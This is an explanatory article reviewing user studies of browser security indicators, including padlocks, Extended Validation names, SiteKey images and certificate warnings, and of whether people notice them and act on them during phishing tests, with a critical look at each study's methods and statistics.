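# Studies of whether people notice and heed browser security indicators

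## What browser security indicators are and how they can fail

Browser security indicators are signs that browsers and websites display to help people judge whether to trust a page. The padlock beside a web address is the best-known example. Others are the address itself, the "Not secure" label next to it, the company name that browsers used to show there for some sites, and the full-page warnings that block a site until the visitor chooses what to do. Some banks added a site-authentication image, a picture the customer picks in advance and the bank shows before asking for the password. Bank of America called its version SiteKey.

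These signs matter most against phishing, in which a fraudster builds a copy of a bank's or shop's website and lures people into typing their passwords into it. The fraudster can easily copy the site's text and logos, but its address is much harder to copy. The defence therefore depends on visitors checking the address, and whatever the browser displays around it, before they trust the page. Researchers have run experiments since the early 2000s to find out whether people do this.

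### Who draws what on the screen

The *browser chrome* is the part of the window that the browser itself draws, such as the address bar, tabs and buttons. It frames the *content area*, where the website can draw whatever it likes, including a padlock. *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) explains that a padlock appears in the browser chrome only when the page arrived over an encrypted connection, while a web designer or a phisher can place one in the page at will. Some honest companies also drew padlocks in their login pages to compensate for the lack of a browser padlock, which would not have helped users learn where to look for a real one.

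Browser engineers call the border between the two parts the *line of death*. Lawrence's *The Line of Death* (2017) explains that people should be safe if they trust only what is above the line, but are in deep trouble if they trust what is below it. Lawrence, who had worked on Microsoft's Internet Explorer, also listed cases where the line is unreliable. The icon and title on a tab sit above it, yet the website supplies both. Some of the browser's own prompts are too big for the address bar and extend down over the page. Chrome for a time marked such prompts as genuine with a small notch across the border, where no website can draw. Lawrence expected most people to fall for a fake notch drawn entirely inside the page, and some sites were already using one. In full-screen mode the site fills the whole display, so there is no line. On Android phones, Chrome hides the address as soon as the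 reader scrolls down, according to *Guidelines for URL Display* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built.

In a *picture-in-picture attack*, a page draws an entire fake browser window inside its content area, with its own address bar and padlock. The line of death helps only people who can tell which program drew what they are looking at. Harbach and Johnson (2026), in *Who am I Talking to?*, call this ability *surface attribution* and note the criticism that the line is too subtle for most people.

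### What HTTPS and a certificate prove

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. To use it, a site's owner needs a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation whose signature browsers accept. To get an ordinary certificate, the owner proves to the authority that they control the domain. The authority then signs the certificate, a file that ties the domain to a cryptographic key. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the signature against its stored list of authorities and checks that the server holds the matching key. If both checks pass, the visitor has reached the domain in the address bar, and nobody on the network between them and the server can read or alter what they send.

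An ordinary certificate proves only that a site's operator controls its domain. A fraudster who registers a domain controls it as much as a bank controls its own, and ordinary certificates are cheap and easy to get, as Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) noted in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, a study by Google's Chrome team. Lawrence gives the example of paypal-account.com. HTTPS can confirm that a visitor has reached that address, which has no relationship with PayPal.

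The padlock indicated only that the connection was encrypted. Many people have taken it to mean that a site is trustworthy in general, a misreading that von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark measured in *It builds trust with the customers*. In 2023, Google replaced the padlock with a neutral icon, starting with Chrome 117. Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the "lock" icon for HTTPS-secured sites* reported two of the reasons: more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows already used HTTPS, and so did nearly all phishing sites. The padlock therefore did little to help people tell fraudulent pages from legitimate ones.

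Extended Validation (EV) certificates were meant to supply the missing information about who runs a site. The certificate authority spends days or weeks checking the legal entity behind the domain, the owner pays extra, and browsers used to display the entity's name beside the address. Even a correct name could puzzle people, as in Thompson and colleagues' example of mint.com, a personal finance site whose certificate named "Intuit Inc." Chrome 77 moved the name into a panel that opens on a click because, Chromium explained, the display did not protect users as intended. Firefox 70 made a similar change, which hanno had requested in *Move EV cert UI out of URL Bar*, an entry in Mozilla's bug tracker.

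### How to read a web address

People must therefore rely mostly on the address to tell who controls a site. The *registrable domain* is the part of the address that shows this, but few people would guess how to pick it out.

Take accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, a fake login address that Thompson and colleagues used in a survey. Someone reading from the left meets "accounts.google.com" and may well stop there. The correct method starts from the other end:

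1. Find where the host name ends. That is the first single slash after "https://", or the end of the address if there is no slash.
2. Moving left from that point, identify the public suffix, an ending under which separate people and companies can register names. Here it is "com".
3. Add the one piece before it. The result is tinyurl.com.

Whoever controls tinyurl.com can put any words in front of it, including "google". The same steps applied to accounts.google.com give google.com, so the page is Google's. Some suffixes have two pieces, such as "co.uk" in bbc.co.uk, where the registrable domain therefore has three. Readers have to know this already because nothing in the address marks it. The site also chooses the words after the slash, so account-update.com/paypal.com/ belongs to account-update.com.

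A person can do all of this correctly and still be fooled by a *look-alike domain*, such as bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w, or paypa1.com, with the number 1 in place of the letter l. Some letters in other alphabets also look the same as Latin ones on screen. Chrome checks for suspicious mixtures of alphabets and, when it finds one, displays the address as a code beginning "xn--".

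### Signs of safety and signs of danger

A *passive indicator*, such as a padlock or a label, appears on the screen without requiring a response. An *active warning* blocks the page until the person chooses what to do. Egelman (2007) distinguished active indicators as those that interrupt a person's task and force a decision.

Chrome has moved from a passive warning to an active one for unencrypted pages. For years it put "Not Secure" beside the address. It now asks the user's permission before making an insecure connection, a change that DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. They wrote that people can overlook the label and that some connections redirect too fast for the browser to display it. Their most serious complaint was that the label appears only after the data and connection have been exposed.

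Indicators also divide into signs of safety (the padlock, the EV name, the SiteKey picture) and signs of danger (the "Not secure" label, the full-page warning). In their slides, Thompson and colleagues compared a car's "check engine" light with an imaginary "engine OK" light. With the second light, a driver whose engine is failing has to notice that the light has gone out.

Any sign of safety can fail because people may not notice when it is missing. A phishing page that lacks the customer's chosen picture otherwise looks normal and shows no warning in the picture's place. To be protected, the visitor has to remember that the picture belongs there, notice that it is gone, and treat its absence as a reason to stop. Dhamija and colleagues wrote that people do not reliably notice a missing indicator, even though the Firefox of the time showed four separate indicators on an encrypted page and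 none on an unencrypted one.

Attackers also have more to gain from faking signs of safety than from faking warnings. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* advises designers to warn people of trouble rather than reassure them, partly because attackers usually gain little by faking a warning. However, some technical-support scams show fake warnings to persuade people that their computer is infected and that they should pay for a repair.

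### Four kinds of failure

Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, models a security message as a communication whose effect depends on several steps in how the recipient processes it. For a browser indicator, this roughly means that the browser must show the indicator in time to be useful, and the person must see it, understand it, believe it and act on it. The attacker must also be unable to copy the indicator. Otherwise, a person may carry out every step properly and still hand over their password.

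A *failure to look* happens when a person doesn't notice a visible indicator. For example, someone paying a parking fine might type in a card number and miss the words "Not secure" above the form because they are looking at the form.

A *failure to understand* happens when a person sees the indicator but does not know what it means. For example, a shopper might notice the padlock on an unfamiliar shop's page and conclude that the shop is honest.

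In a *decision to proceed*, the person sees the indicator, understands it and continues anyway. For example, a traveller who meets a full-page warning on the way to a bus timetable might click through, reasoning that a timetable contains nothing secret. This may be sensible, so an ignored warning is not necessarily a mistake. The category also includes people who notice an indicator but don't believe it. Egelman wrote that people who notice passive indicators tend not to trust them because they trust the look of the page more.

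The last kind of failure is an *indistinguishable forgery*, a fake display that users cannot tell from the real one by looking. For example, a malicious website may offer a "sign in with Google" button that opens a fake browser window, drawn inside the web page, showing Google's real address. A user can check the address, read it correctly and still give the site their password.

These kinds of failure do not cover cases where the browser never shows the indicator, as with a very fast redirect. The fault there is in the browser's design. Otherwise the division fits what practitioners describe. Stark (2019), a member of the Chrome team, said in the talk *The URLephant in the Room* that many people rarely notice the address bar and do not know how to interpret an address, and that some malicious addresses would fool even an expert. Dhamija and colleagues had earlier sorted the causes of phishing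 into lack of knowledge, visual deception and bounded attention.

These failures need different remedies. An interruption may protect someone who was not looking. When people cannot detect a forgery by looking, teaching them to look harder does not help, so the software has to do the checking.

It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. Lawrence describes a 2007 meeting at which visitors from a large financial company showed a colour print of a browser window. They had passed it around their whole information security department, and nobody could tell that it showed a picture-in-picture attack. Lawrence saw it at once because the outer window had Windows Vista styling and the window inside it had Windows XP styling. So a high failure rate does not by itself establish that a forgery was undetectable, and researchers also have to check whether there was a visible difference.

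### Two ways to run the experiment

In one common design, participants know that they are judging websites. Dhamija and colleagues showed 22 people 20 websites on a laptop and asked them to imagine following an emailed link to find out whether each site was real or fake. Researchers call this *priming*, which means telling participants, or hinting to them, that the study is about security.

Primed studies, which tell participants to look for signs of a fake, cannot measure how much attention people pay to those signs in everyday browsing. A bank customer at home is there to pay a bill and thinks about security second, if at all. Dhamija and colleagues accepted this limit but argued that if a fake deceives people who are on the lookout, it will probably deceive people who are not. A participant who catches a fake, however, has shown that they can read the sign when asked, but might not look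 at it otherwise. Surveys have a milder form of the same problem, and von Zezschwitz and colleagues cautioned that respondents may think about the padlock more than they would while browsing. Primed studies can still reveal misunderstandings and good forgeries, since people who are trying hard and still get it wrong have probably not just forgotten to look.

The alternative is to give participants an unrelated task and stage an attack while they do it. Egelman, Cranor and Hong used this method in *You've Been Warned* (2008), with sixty participants who believed they were in a study of online shopping. According to *Usable Security Warnings*, a set of course slides, participants bought paperclips on Amazon, answered questions about the experience and then checked their email for the receipt. The researchers had also sent them a phishing message with links chosen to trigger the browser's warnings.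 The slides add that the design is awkward because participants have to feel under attack without being at any real risk.

A staged attack can measure attention, but its basic result is ambiguous. Someone who types a password into a page with no padlock may not have looked for one, may not have known what it meant, or may not have cared. Researchers have to interview people afterwards or track their eyes to distinguish these explanations.

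People also behave differently in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues note that studies of browser warnings found higher *click-through rates* (the share of displayed warnings that people dismiss to continue to the page) in the laboratory than in real use. A likely reason is that participants assume the researchers will not let them come to harm. If so, staged attacks understate how careful people are, while primed studies overstate it. Browser makers can avoid both problems by changing an indicator for a random share of their users and counting what those users do, although the counts don't explain why they do it.

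## Twenty-two people judging real and fake websites, 2006

In the summer of 2005, Dhamija and colleagues collected about 200 phishing sites from emails that they and people around them had received, with more from an anti-spam firm. They chose nine that represented the brands and tricks of the time, built three more using advanced attacks missing from their collection, and added seven genuine sites, for a total of 19. A twentieth site, always shown last, triggered a browser certificate warning and led into an interview.

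The fakes were working copies with images and links. The researchers changed the laptop's settings so that Firefox displayed each address as victims had seen it. Participants opened the sites from a list labelled "Website 1", "Website 2" and so on, so they did not know which company to expect. They could click on anything. For each site, they said whether it was real or fake, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their reasoning.

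The 22 participants were university staff and students aged 18 to 56, and 19 worked or studied in non-technical fields. Eighteen participants regularly banked or paid bills online. All 22 knew that their task was to identify fake websites.

### The scores

The participants classified 11.6 of the 19 sites correctly on average, or 61%, with individual scores from 6 to 18. Twelve of the sites were fake, so someone who labeled every site fake would have scored 12, slightly above the average, and someone who labeled every site real would have scored 7.

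Participants rejected the fake sites in 140 of 264 judgements (53%) and accepted the genuine ones in 116 of 154 (75%). They could tell the two apart to some extent, since random guessing would have led them to reject real and fake sites equally often. They were generally very sure of their answers whether right or wrong, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

Some of the errors on genuine sites were reasonable. Seventeen people rejected the stockbroker E*Trade's page for mobile phones, which had no graphics and was at etrade.everypath.com. E*Trade had hired another firm to host the page, but the address gave no sign of this. Anyone who correctly identified the registrable domain as everypath.com would have had good reason to be suspicious.

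### Five ways of judging a site

Dhamija and colleagues sorted the participants by the evidence they used to judge the websites, based on what they did, what they said while judging and how they answered questions afterwards.

| Evidence used | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Page content only | 5 | 23% |
| Content and domain name | 8 | 36% |
| Content, domain name and "https" | 2 | 9% |
| All of these and the browser's padlock | 5 | 23% |
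| All of these and the site's certificate | 2 | 9% |

The five people who judged the sites only by their content looked at logos, layout, working links and the quality of the writing. They had the five lowest scores: 6, 7, 7, 9 and 9. They averaged 7.6, barely more than they would have got by trusting every site, while the other 17 people averaged 12.8. One of the five typed her username and password into some of the sites to find out whether she had an account there, and saw no harm in doing so.

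The paper's abstract conflates two findings in its statement that 23% of participants did not look at the browser's cues, "leading to incorrect choices 40% of the time". The whole group's error rate was roughly 40%. The five participants who ignored the browser's cues were wrong about 60% of the time.

These shares are also imprecise because the group was so small. If the 22 had been a random sample of computer users, a 95% confidence interval for the content-only share would run from about 10% to 43%. They were not, so the real uncertainty is larger. The small sample also limits the finding that age, sex, education and hours of computer use made no significant difference. Men averaged 13 and women 10.5, and a study of this size cannot establish whether that gap was due to chance. The researchers called for a larger study to settle it.

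Tsow and Jakobsson's *Deceit and Deception* examined part of the question with a larger sample. It had 398 people, mostly students aged 17 to 22, rate screenshots of emails and web pages on a five-point scale from "certainly phishing" to "certainly not phishing". Deceptive addresses that suited the page, such as www-wellsfargo.com, still received high authenticity ratings. Signs of encryption affected the ratings, but much less than the address did. These participants also knew that they were looking for phishing, and they could not click on anything, so the study makes up for the 2006 experiment's small sample but not its other weaknesses.

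### Three causes, and the one the experiment could not test

Before the experiment, Dhamija and colleagues studied about 200 attacks in an archive kept by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, and worked out how each would mislead its victims. They attributed the attacks' success to visual deception and to victims' lack of knowledge and limited attention.

A person who lacks knowledge may think that www.ebay-members-security.com belongs to eBay, or may trust a padlock drawn on the page.

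Visual deception can fool even people who have this knowledge. They may misread www.paypai.com as PayPal's address or mistake a picture of a window for a real one. Some imitations contain a difference that a careful person can see, so this cause is broader than indistinguishable forgery, though the two overlap.

With bounded attention, a person knows the signs and could recognize the imitation, but is busy with something else and does not notice that a sign is wrong or missing.

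The experiment supported the first two causes. It could not test the third, and the researchers wrote that their design "precludes testing for lack of attention" because they had asked participants to focus on security. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of how many people are too distracted to check the address bar. These five people were looking for fakes and had no other task, and they ignored the address bar because it meant nothing to them. One said of the letters and numbers in it, "I'm not sure what they are supposed to say". A more eye-catching address bar would not have helped that participant much.

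In interviews, four participants had no idea what the padlock meant, and five connected it with security but could not say what it secured. Fifteen said they never paid attention to it. Firefox also turned the address bar yellow on encrypted pages, but 17 people did not notice this during the study. Of the five who did, three did not know what the colour meant, and one Firefox user had thought it was part of the website's design. Some participants gave more weight to a padlock inside the page than to the browser's own.

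Dhamija and colleagues added two causes they had not expected. Seven participants had never heard of phishing, and some did not know that anyone could fake a website. Others had firm but mistaken ideas about what made a site safe. For example, they trusted professional images and animations, and distrusted banks' separate login pages because these looked bare.

### Two v's in place of a w

The most successful fake was an exact copy of the Bank of the West home page, hosted at www.bankofthevvest.com. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants.

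Seventeen people cited the page's content as a reason for their decision. Many of them reloaded the page to watch its animated bear again. One person trusted the site because the bear "would take a lot of effort to copy", but a phisher can copy an animation as easily as a logo.

Six participants tried to check the site by clicking on the logo of Verisign, a certificate authority. This opened a window with a genuine Verisign page confirming the certificate of www.bankofthewest.com, but any website could link to that page. To detect the fake, a participant had to compare the address in the new window with the one in the address bar and notice that the latter had two v's in place of the w. Another participant followed a link to the Chinese version of the site, which took her to the real bank's site, and concluded that a fake could never be so good.

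Three people said they accepted the site mainly because its address looked correct. One of them had an account at the bank and expert knowledge of security, and was one of the two participants who checked certificates. He recognised "BOW/index.html" at the end of the address, but the owner of any site can choose that part.

Only one participant saw the double v. She was the oldest person in the study and had no security knowledge. The other person who rejected the site did so because a date on the page was outdated.

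The typeface is part of the explanation. Jackson, Simon and colleagues used the same address in September 2006 for *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, and it fooled a smaller share of people. Their participants used Internet Explorer 7 on Windows XP, where the address bar left a visible gap between the two v's. Firefox on the Mac left no gap, so the pair looked very much like a w. Internet Explorer's certificate window also used a font with no gap, and one participant who looked there instead of at the address bar accepted the fake.

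The experiments differed in more than the font. Jackson and colleagues had their participants log in to the genuine site first, which may have made the copy easier to catch. Still, the comparison shows that the kind of failure can depend on the font. On the Mac, the fake address was almost indistinguishable from the real one, although one person did detect it. On Windows, people could see the difference if they looked closely. A program that compares the characters would find two v's on either machine.

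One participant opened a second browser window, typed in addresses by hand and compared the pages he reached with the ones in the study, so his check did not depend on the shape of the letters. Sometimes he also searched for the company on Yahoo. He had done this at home since a relative fell for a PayPal phishing attack. He scored 18 out of 19, but few people would go to this trouble for every site they visit.

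### A PayPal page with its own address bar

The second most successful fake, a PayPal page, imitated the browser as well as the website. It used XUL, the language Mozilla used for Firefox's own toolbars, to draw a false address bar, status bar and signs of encryption. It fooled 18 of the 22 participants, which the paper gives as 81%. Those who accepted it rated their confidence at 4.5 out of 5 on average, while the four who rejected it averaged 3.0.

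People who had learned to check for a padlock and "https" would have found both. A cruder PayPal fake, which placed a screenshot of the genuine encrypted page inside a fraudulent one, fooled half the participants. So the quality of the imitation seems to matter, although two pages are too few to measure how much.

This result also depends on the browsers of the time. Sobey (2008), in a master's thesis, describes how web pages could once hide the browser's real address bar with a standard command, and how earlier researchers had replaced address bars with convincing copies. Internet Explorer 7 prevented this by requiring every window to show its address bar. Picture-in-picture attacks, which Jackson and colleagues tested, were still possible, but the real address bar would remain visible above the fake window.

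### The certificate warning

The last site used a self-signed certificate, which its owner had issued without a certificate authority. Firefox displayed a dialog box asking whether to accept the certificate, with the option to accept it for that session selected by default. Fifteen of the 22 participants immediately clicked "OK" without reading the text.

Afterwards, the researchers asked people what they had just accepted or declined. Only one person could explain it correctly. Eighteen did not know, and three were wrong: one thought it concerned cookies, another saved passwords and the third spyware. So even the people who stopped to read mostly did not understand the choice, and it would be wrong to say that the fifteen knowingly took a risk. The researchers did observe people failing to read a dialog in front of them, despite the instruction to focus on security. But it was a single dialog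 at the end of a long session, and its default favoured acceptance.

### The test repeated with an eye tracker, 2015

In *Why phishing still works*, Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015) ran a similar test, using an eye tracker to record where on the screen participants looked. The 21 participants judged 24 websites, 14 of them fake. They used Google Chrome because the researchers thought it had the most prominent security indicators of the browsers they had compared. To imitate Carleton University, where most participants came from, the team bought the domain cartelon.ca and an ordinary certificate for it.

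In a 2015 study by Alsharnouby and colleagues, participants detected 53% of the fakes, the same rate as in 2006. The researchers described this as essentially equal to a random guess, which is too harsh, because participants rejected only 21% of the genuine sites. The researchers also reported a modest improvement in overall accuracy, from 58% in the 2006 study to 64%. The 58% seems to come from dividing the 2006 mean by 20 sites instead of 19. The correct figure is 61%, which halves the improvement. The remaining three points are weak evidence that people or browsers had got better, because the 2015 study left out odd-looking genuine sites like E*Trade's mobile page. All of the 2015 participants knew what phishing was, which was not true in 2006.

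The eye tracker showed that participants spent 85% of their viewing time on the page content, 9% on irrelevant parts of the browser chrome and 6% on the address and security indicators. They took 87 seconds on average to decide about each site, so they were not rushing.

People who spent a larger share of their time looking at the chrome tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.55, so differences in looking time account for roughly 30% of the variation in scores (0.55 squared). For time spent on the indicators alone, the correlation was 0.40. Individuals varied a lot around this trend. One participant spent 43% of the time on the chrome and scored 21 out of 24, but another spent only 5% and scored 18.

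These correlations do not show that looking caused the better scores. People who know how to read an address have more reason to look at it, so that knowledge may explain both the looking and the scores. General technical skill did not predict success. Of the four participants with engineering backgrounds, one finished fifth and another last.

Several results suggest that participants gained little from looking at indicators they didn't understand. Every participant looked at the address bar at some point, and 90% glanced at the padlock, yet only three of the 21 noticed the misspelling in cartelon.ca. Others rejected the two pages at this address for mistaken reasons, such as believing that the accurate content was out of date. Only one participant understood how a web address is structured. The 53% figure therefore overstates how often participants found the real evidence that a site was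 fake.

The participant who paid the most attention to padlocks did particularly badly on the bank sites. The researchers had given four of the five fake bank sites valid certificates, so Chrome showed a green padlock on each, and he accepted all four. He rejected the fifth because its padlock carried a yellow warning sign. He noticed the padlocks but mistook encryption for proof that a site was honest.

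Chrome already showed the domain in black and the rest of the address in grey to help users, but none of the participants noticed. Other researchers have tested this kind of highlighting directly. *Tracking users' fixations when evaluating the validity of a web site* mentions an earlier online experiment by the same team, who found little evidence that highlighting worked, even after telling participants to look at the address bar.

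The 2015 test also included a deliberately crude fake browser. An image of browser chrome with Amazon's address and a green padlock sat at the top of the page, directly below the real address bar, which showed a different address and no padlock. Eight of the 21 participants accepted it. Alsharnouby and colleagues had expected more people to find two address bars suspicious, and they wondered whether browser toolbars had gotten people used to clutter.

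The certificate warning had nearly the opposite result from 2006. Fifteen of the 21 participants turned back when Chrome showed its full-page red warning for a genuine university survey. This warning was much more forceful than the old dialog box, but the sites and tasks also differed, so the warning's design may not explain the whole change.

### Looking before and after a hint

In both experiments, the researchers had told people to look for fakes. An earlier eye-tracking study gives an idea of how much that matters. Whalen and Inkpen (2005), in *Gathering evidence*, recorded people's gaze as they used websites, first without mentioning security and then after priming them to think about it. According to *Comparative Eye Tracking of Experts and Novices in Web Single Sign-on* (Arianezhad, Camp and colleagues, 2012), none of the 16 participants looked at the security indicators before the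 priming. After it, 11 looked at the padlock and 7 looked at "https".

The 2006 experiment could not detect this failure to look. Whalen and Inkpen's study was small, and they called it preliminary, but a change from none to 11 out of 16 is hard to attribute to chance. Even the primed participants rarely used certificate information, almost none clicked on the padlock to see it, and they stopped looking for security information once they had signed in.

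Dhamija and colleagues had to trust what participants said about their own attention. The eye-tracking recordings from the 2005 study also let researchers check such reports. Twelve people in that study said they had looked for the padlock or a similar key icon, and the recordings confirmed that 11 of them had. All seven who said they had looked for "https" had done so. Sobey adds that the tracker recorded people searching for the padlock in the wrong part of the screen, which they might not have reported.

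Arianezhad and colleagues later found that people sometimes look at security indicators without being prompted. They told 19 participants that the study was about social media, didn't mention security in the instructions, and had most of them log in to other websites with their own Facebook accounts. Most participants looked at or near the "https" or the domain name at least once. At the first Facebook login, the nine novices looked at the indicators for an average of 0.8 seconds, and the six people with security expertise for 1.8 seconds. At the next login, the novices averaged zero. People who were good with computers but had no security expertise looked no more than the novices did.

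Glances this short are difficult to interpret. The eye tracker was typically off by 40 to 50 pixels, and some of the indicators were closer together than that, although the team recalibrated it at the points that mattered. Even a gaze that lands on an address does not prove the person read it. None of the tasks included a fake site, so nobody can tell from these recordings whether the glances would have protected anyone.

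## Bank customers whose padlock and SiteKey image disappeared, 2007

A glance at the address bar protects people only if they stop when something there is wrong. To test whether they do, researchers have to tamper with the security indicators while people log in to an account they care about. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues did this with customers' own bank accounts in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), which was also the first experiment on site-authentication images. Several large American financial companies had recently adopted these images.

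### How the picture works at login

In 2005 a council of US banking regulators concluded that passwords alone did not keep out identity thieves, and asked banks to find something better. *Study Finds Security Flaws on Web Sites of Major Banks*, a New York Times report (Stone, 2007), said that banks did not want to make customers install software or carry a code-generating gadget. PassMark Security, a Silicon Valley firm, sold a system that required neither, and Bank of America launched it as SiteKey in June 2005. SiteKey was optional at first, but Finextra's *Bank of America makes two factor authentication compulsory* reported that the bank would soon require it of its 14.5 million online customers, in the states where it was available.

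When signing up, a customer picks a small picture, writes a short phrase to go with it, and answers three personal questions. After that, logging in takes two pages:

1. The customer types a username on the first page, and sometimes their home state, but no password.
2. The bank's server checks for a cookie, a small file that it left in the customer's browser on an earlier visit. Browsers send a cookie back only to the site that set it.
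3. If the cookie is missing, the bank does not recognise the computer, so it asks one of the personal questions. With the cookie, the customer skips this step.
4. The second page shows the picture and phrase above the password box.
5. The customer checks them and types the password only if they are right.

A phisher who copies the bank's pages does not know which picture belongs to which customer, so the fake page should not show the right one. The protection therefore depends entirely on customers noticing this and not entering their passwords.

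### Sixty-seven customers and a doctored connection

Schechter and colleagues recruited customers of one bank with flyers around Harvard, offering $25 to "help make online banking better". They did not name the bank, but Stone identified it as Bank of America. Of the 67 participants, 61 were students, none of them in computer science or engineering, and 35 were aged 18 to 21. Each used a laptop running Internet Explorer 6, alone in a classroom where nobody else could see the screen.

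The researchers divided the participants into three groups. Nineteen people played a doctor doing banking errands and used an account made for the study. Another 20 played the same doctor but read an extra paragraph saying the doctor wanted to keep the password from anyone who might misuse it. The remaining 28 used their own accounts, and their instructions did not mention security.

All participants began by looking up the number of cash machines in a postal district, which required no login. They then logged in four times to find their account balance, the time of their last login, the date of their last transaction and the date of their last statement. To protect their privacy, they reported only whether a harmless part of each answer, such as the pennies in the balance, was odd or even.

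The first login was normal. For the other three, a proxy on the laptop (a program that sits between the browser and the internet and can rewrite pages on the way) introduced signs of an attack, always in the same order:

- **No HTTPS.** The password page arrived without "https" in its address and without the padlock that Internet Explorer 6 displayed at the bottom of the window.
- **No picture.** HTTPS was still missing, and a notice replaced the picture and phrase. It explained that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" feature, and asked customers to get in touch if their picture did not return within 24 hours. The heading misspelled "maintenance".
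- **A warning page.** A full-page certificate warning, copied from a test version of Internet Explorer 7, appeared in place of the password page. It recommended closing the site but offered a link to continue.

The researchers limited their deception to making people think they were less safe than they were. The proxy kept an encrypted connection to the real bank, though participants couldn't see this. It recorded whether a participant submitted a password, but not the password itself.

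### How many people typed their passwords

| Sign of attack | Role-playing | Role-playing, primed | Own account | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No HTTPS | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 | 63 of 63 (100%) |
| No picture | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| Warning page | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 | 30 of 57 (53%) |

The most relevant results for SiteKey are those of the 25 customers who used their own accounts, because they had their own money at stake and had chosen the missing picture themselves. Of these, 23 (92%) continued without the picture. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 74% to 99%. The two who stopped both gave the missing picture as their reason, and both stopped again at the warning page.

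The totals shrink from row to row because the researchers compared the proxy's record with what participants reported, and excluded anyone whose behaviour they could not confirm from that row and all later ones. They excluded four people at the first stage. Two had not followed the instructions and never saw the password page, one seems to have reset her login details, and one reported typing a password that the proxy had not recorded. At the next stage, they excluded three people who never reached the page with the missing picture.

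The last three exclusions affect the results more. All three people were using their own accounts and said they had typed their passwords after the warning, but the proxy recorded no password from any of them. Of the 25 customers using their own accounts, 8 (32%) went past the warning if the proxy's record is correct, or 11 (44%) if what the participants said is correct.

### Whether playing a role made people careless

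Security researchers often ask participants to play an invented character with a dummy account, so that nobody risks real money. Schechter and colleagues tested whether this changes how people behave. They scored the 57 participants with complete records by how many signs of attack each ignored before first refusing to log in, then compared the groups' scores.

People using their own accounts were more careful than all the role players combined (p = 0.037). If role-playing made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. They were also more careful than the primed role players alone (p = 0.038). They were more careful than the unprimed role players too, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.184).

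This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how to count three people whose own reports contradicted the proxy. Counting them as having logged in raises the main p-value from 0.037 to about 0.10, and counting them as having stopped lowers it to about 0.01. The effect is still plausible. Participants in Whalen and Inkpen's 2005 eye-tracking study, who used invented card details, said they took no care of the data because it was not theirs. This may be part of the reason none of them looked at the padlock before the researchers mentioned security.

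Role-playing cannot explain the first two rows of the table, though. When the padlock was missing, everyone in both groups logged in. When the picture was missing, all 35 role players and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts logged in. The groups differed clearly only at the warning page, where 63% of role players continued, compared with 36% of people using their own accounts. Having something to lose seems to have made people more careful mainly when the sign of danger was impossible to miss.

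The primed group did slightly worse than the unprimed one, which surprised the researchers, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.489). The priming was also weak, since it described an imaginary doctor's worries without explaining what to check.

### Did they not notice, or not mind?

The proxy recorded who submitted a password, and few participants said what they had seen, so the experiment does not establish that most of the customers failed to notice the missing SiteKey images. Stone reported that they "did not notice when the SiteKey images were absent", and many later summaries put it the same way.

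The missing padlock is the change participants are most likely to have overlooked. The task sheets asked about any difficulties, and nobody mentioned it. In the final questionnaire, three people mentioned the HTTPS indicators while explaining their response to something else, so at least a few knew that such indicators existed. Even a careful check of the registrable domain would have found nothing wrong, because participants were at the bank's own web address throughout.

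The missing picture is harder to interpret because the researchers replaced it with a false notice that the bank was upgrading the system. Some customers may have noticed that the picture was gone, believed the notice and reasonably carried on. Others may have overlooked both the missing picture and the notice. Nobody knows how many of the 58 belong to each group.

The maintenance notice was a fair test of the picture as a defence, since a phisher can write one too. Gutmann (2017), in *So please tell me. Why is my solution wrong?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, listed such a notice among the easy ways to defeat site images, along with showing a broken-image icon or leaving the picture out. Gutmann called this the "Simon Says problem", after the children's game in which players must not obey an order that lacks the words "Simon says". A phisher may not need a notice at all. Windley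 (2007), in *Security Indicators Are Largely Ignored*, suggested that most people who found their picture missing would assume they had reached a different login page that didn't use it. PayPal, for example, had several different login pages.

The warning replaced the page that participants wanted, so nobody could overlook it. The 30 people who went past it had seen it, though they may not have read or understood it. One of them wrote that they ignored the warning and entered the password "on seeing the proper" picture. For this person, SiteKey did harm because the reassurance of the picture outweighed the warning.

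The fixed order makes it impossible to tell how much more effective the warning was than the other signs. By the time the warning appeared, two odd but harmless logins might have made people more suspicious or more willing to continue. Anyone who clicked through also had to retype their username, a side effect of the proxy that may have deterred some people. But the researchers did not reproduce the red address bar that Internet Explorer 7 displayed after a click-through, which might have stopped others.

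### Objections to the experiment

Patrick (2007), a psychologist, liked the research but thought it overstated how often people ignore security indicators. In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, Patrick argued that participants try to give researchers what they seem to want. These participants were on a campus, with formal task sheets and researchers who would not answer questions about the tasks, and they could finish only by logging in. Patrick compared their position to that of participants in Milgram's obedience experiments, who gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks because a researcher told them to. The bank study also raised the risk step by step, which may have made its participants even more compliant.

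Patrick also suspected that the study had lost its most cautious recruits. Three people refused to sign the consent form because they were worried about their banking data, and five more said they could not remember their login details, which may have been a polite way of refusing.

Schiffman (2007), in *Not The Emperor's New Security Studies*, replied to an early version of this critique and disclosed that he worked with Dhamija and had reviewed drafts of the paper. He pointed out that someone who does not want researchers near their bank account will not necessarily check for a picture at home, and that people often forget passwords. Patrick had also complained that the researchers never confirmed that participants felt at risk. Schiffman replied that this was the point of such a study, because designers have to plan for users who do not realise that ignoring a security sign is dangerous.

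The selection problem does not matter much. If all three refusers had joined the own-account group and withheld their passwords when the picture disappeared, the share logging in would have fallen from 92% to 82%. Adding the five forgetful people on the same assumption would have lowered it to 70%, still a large majority.

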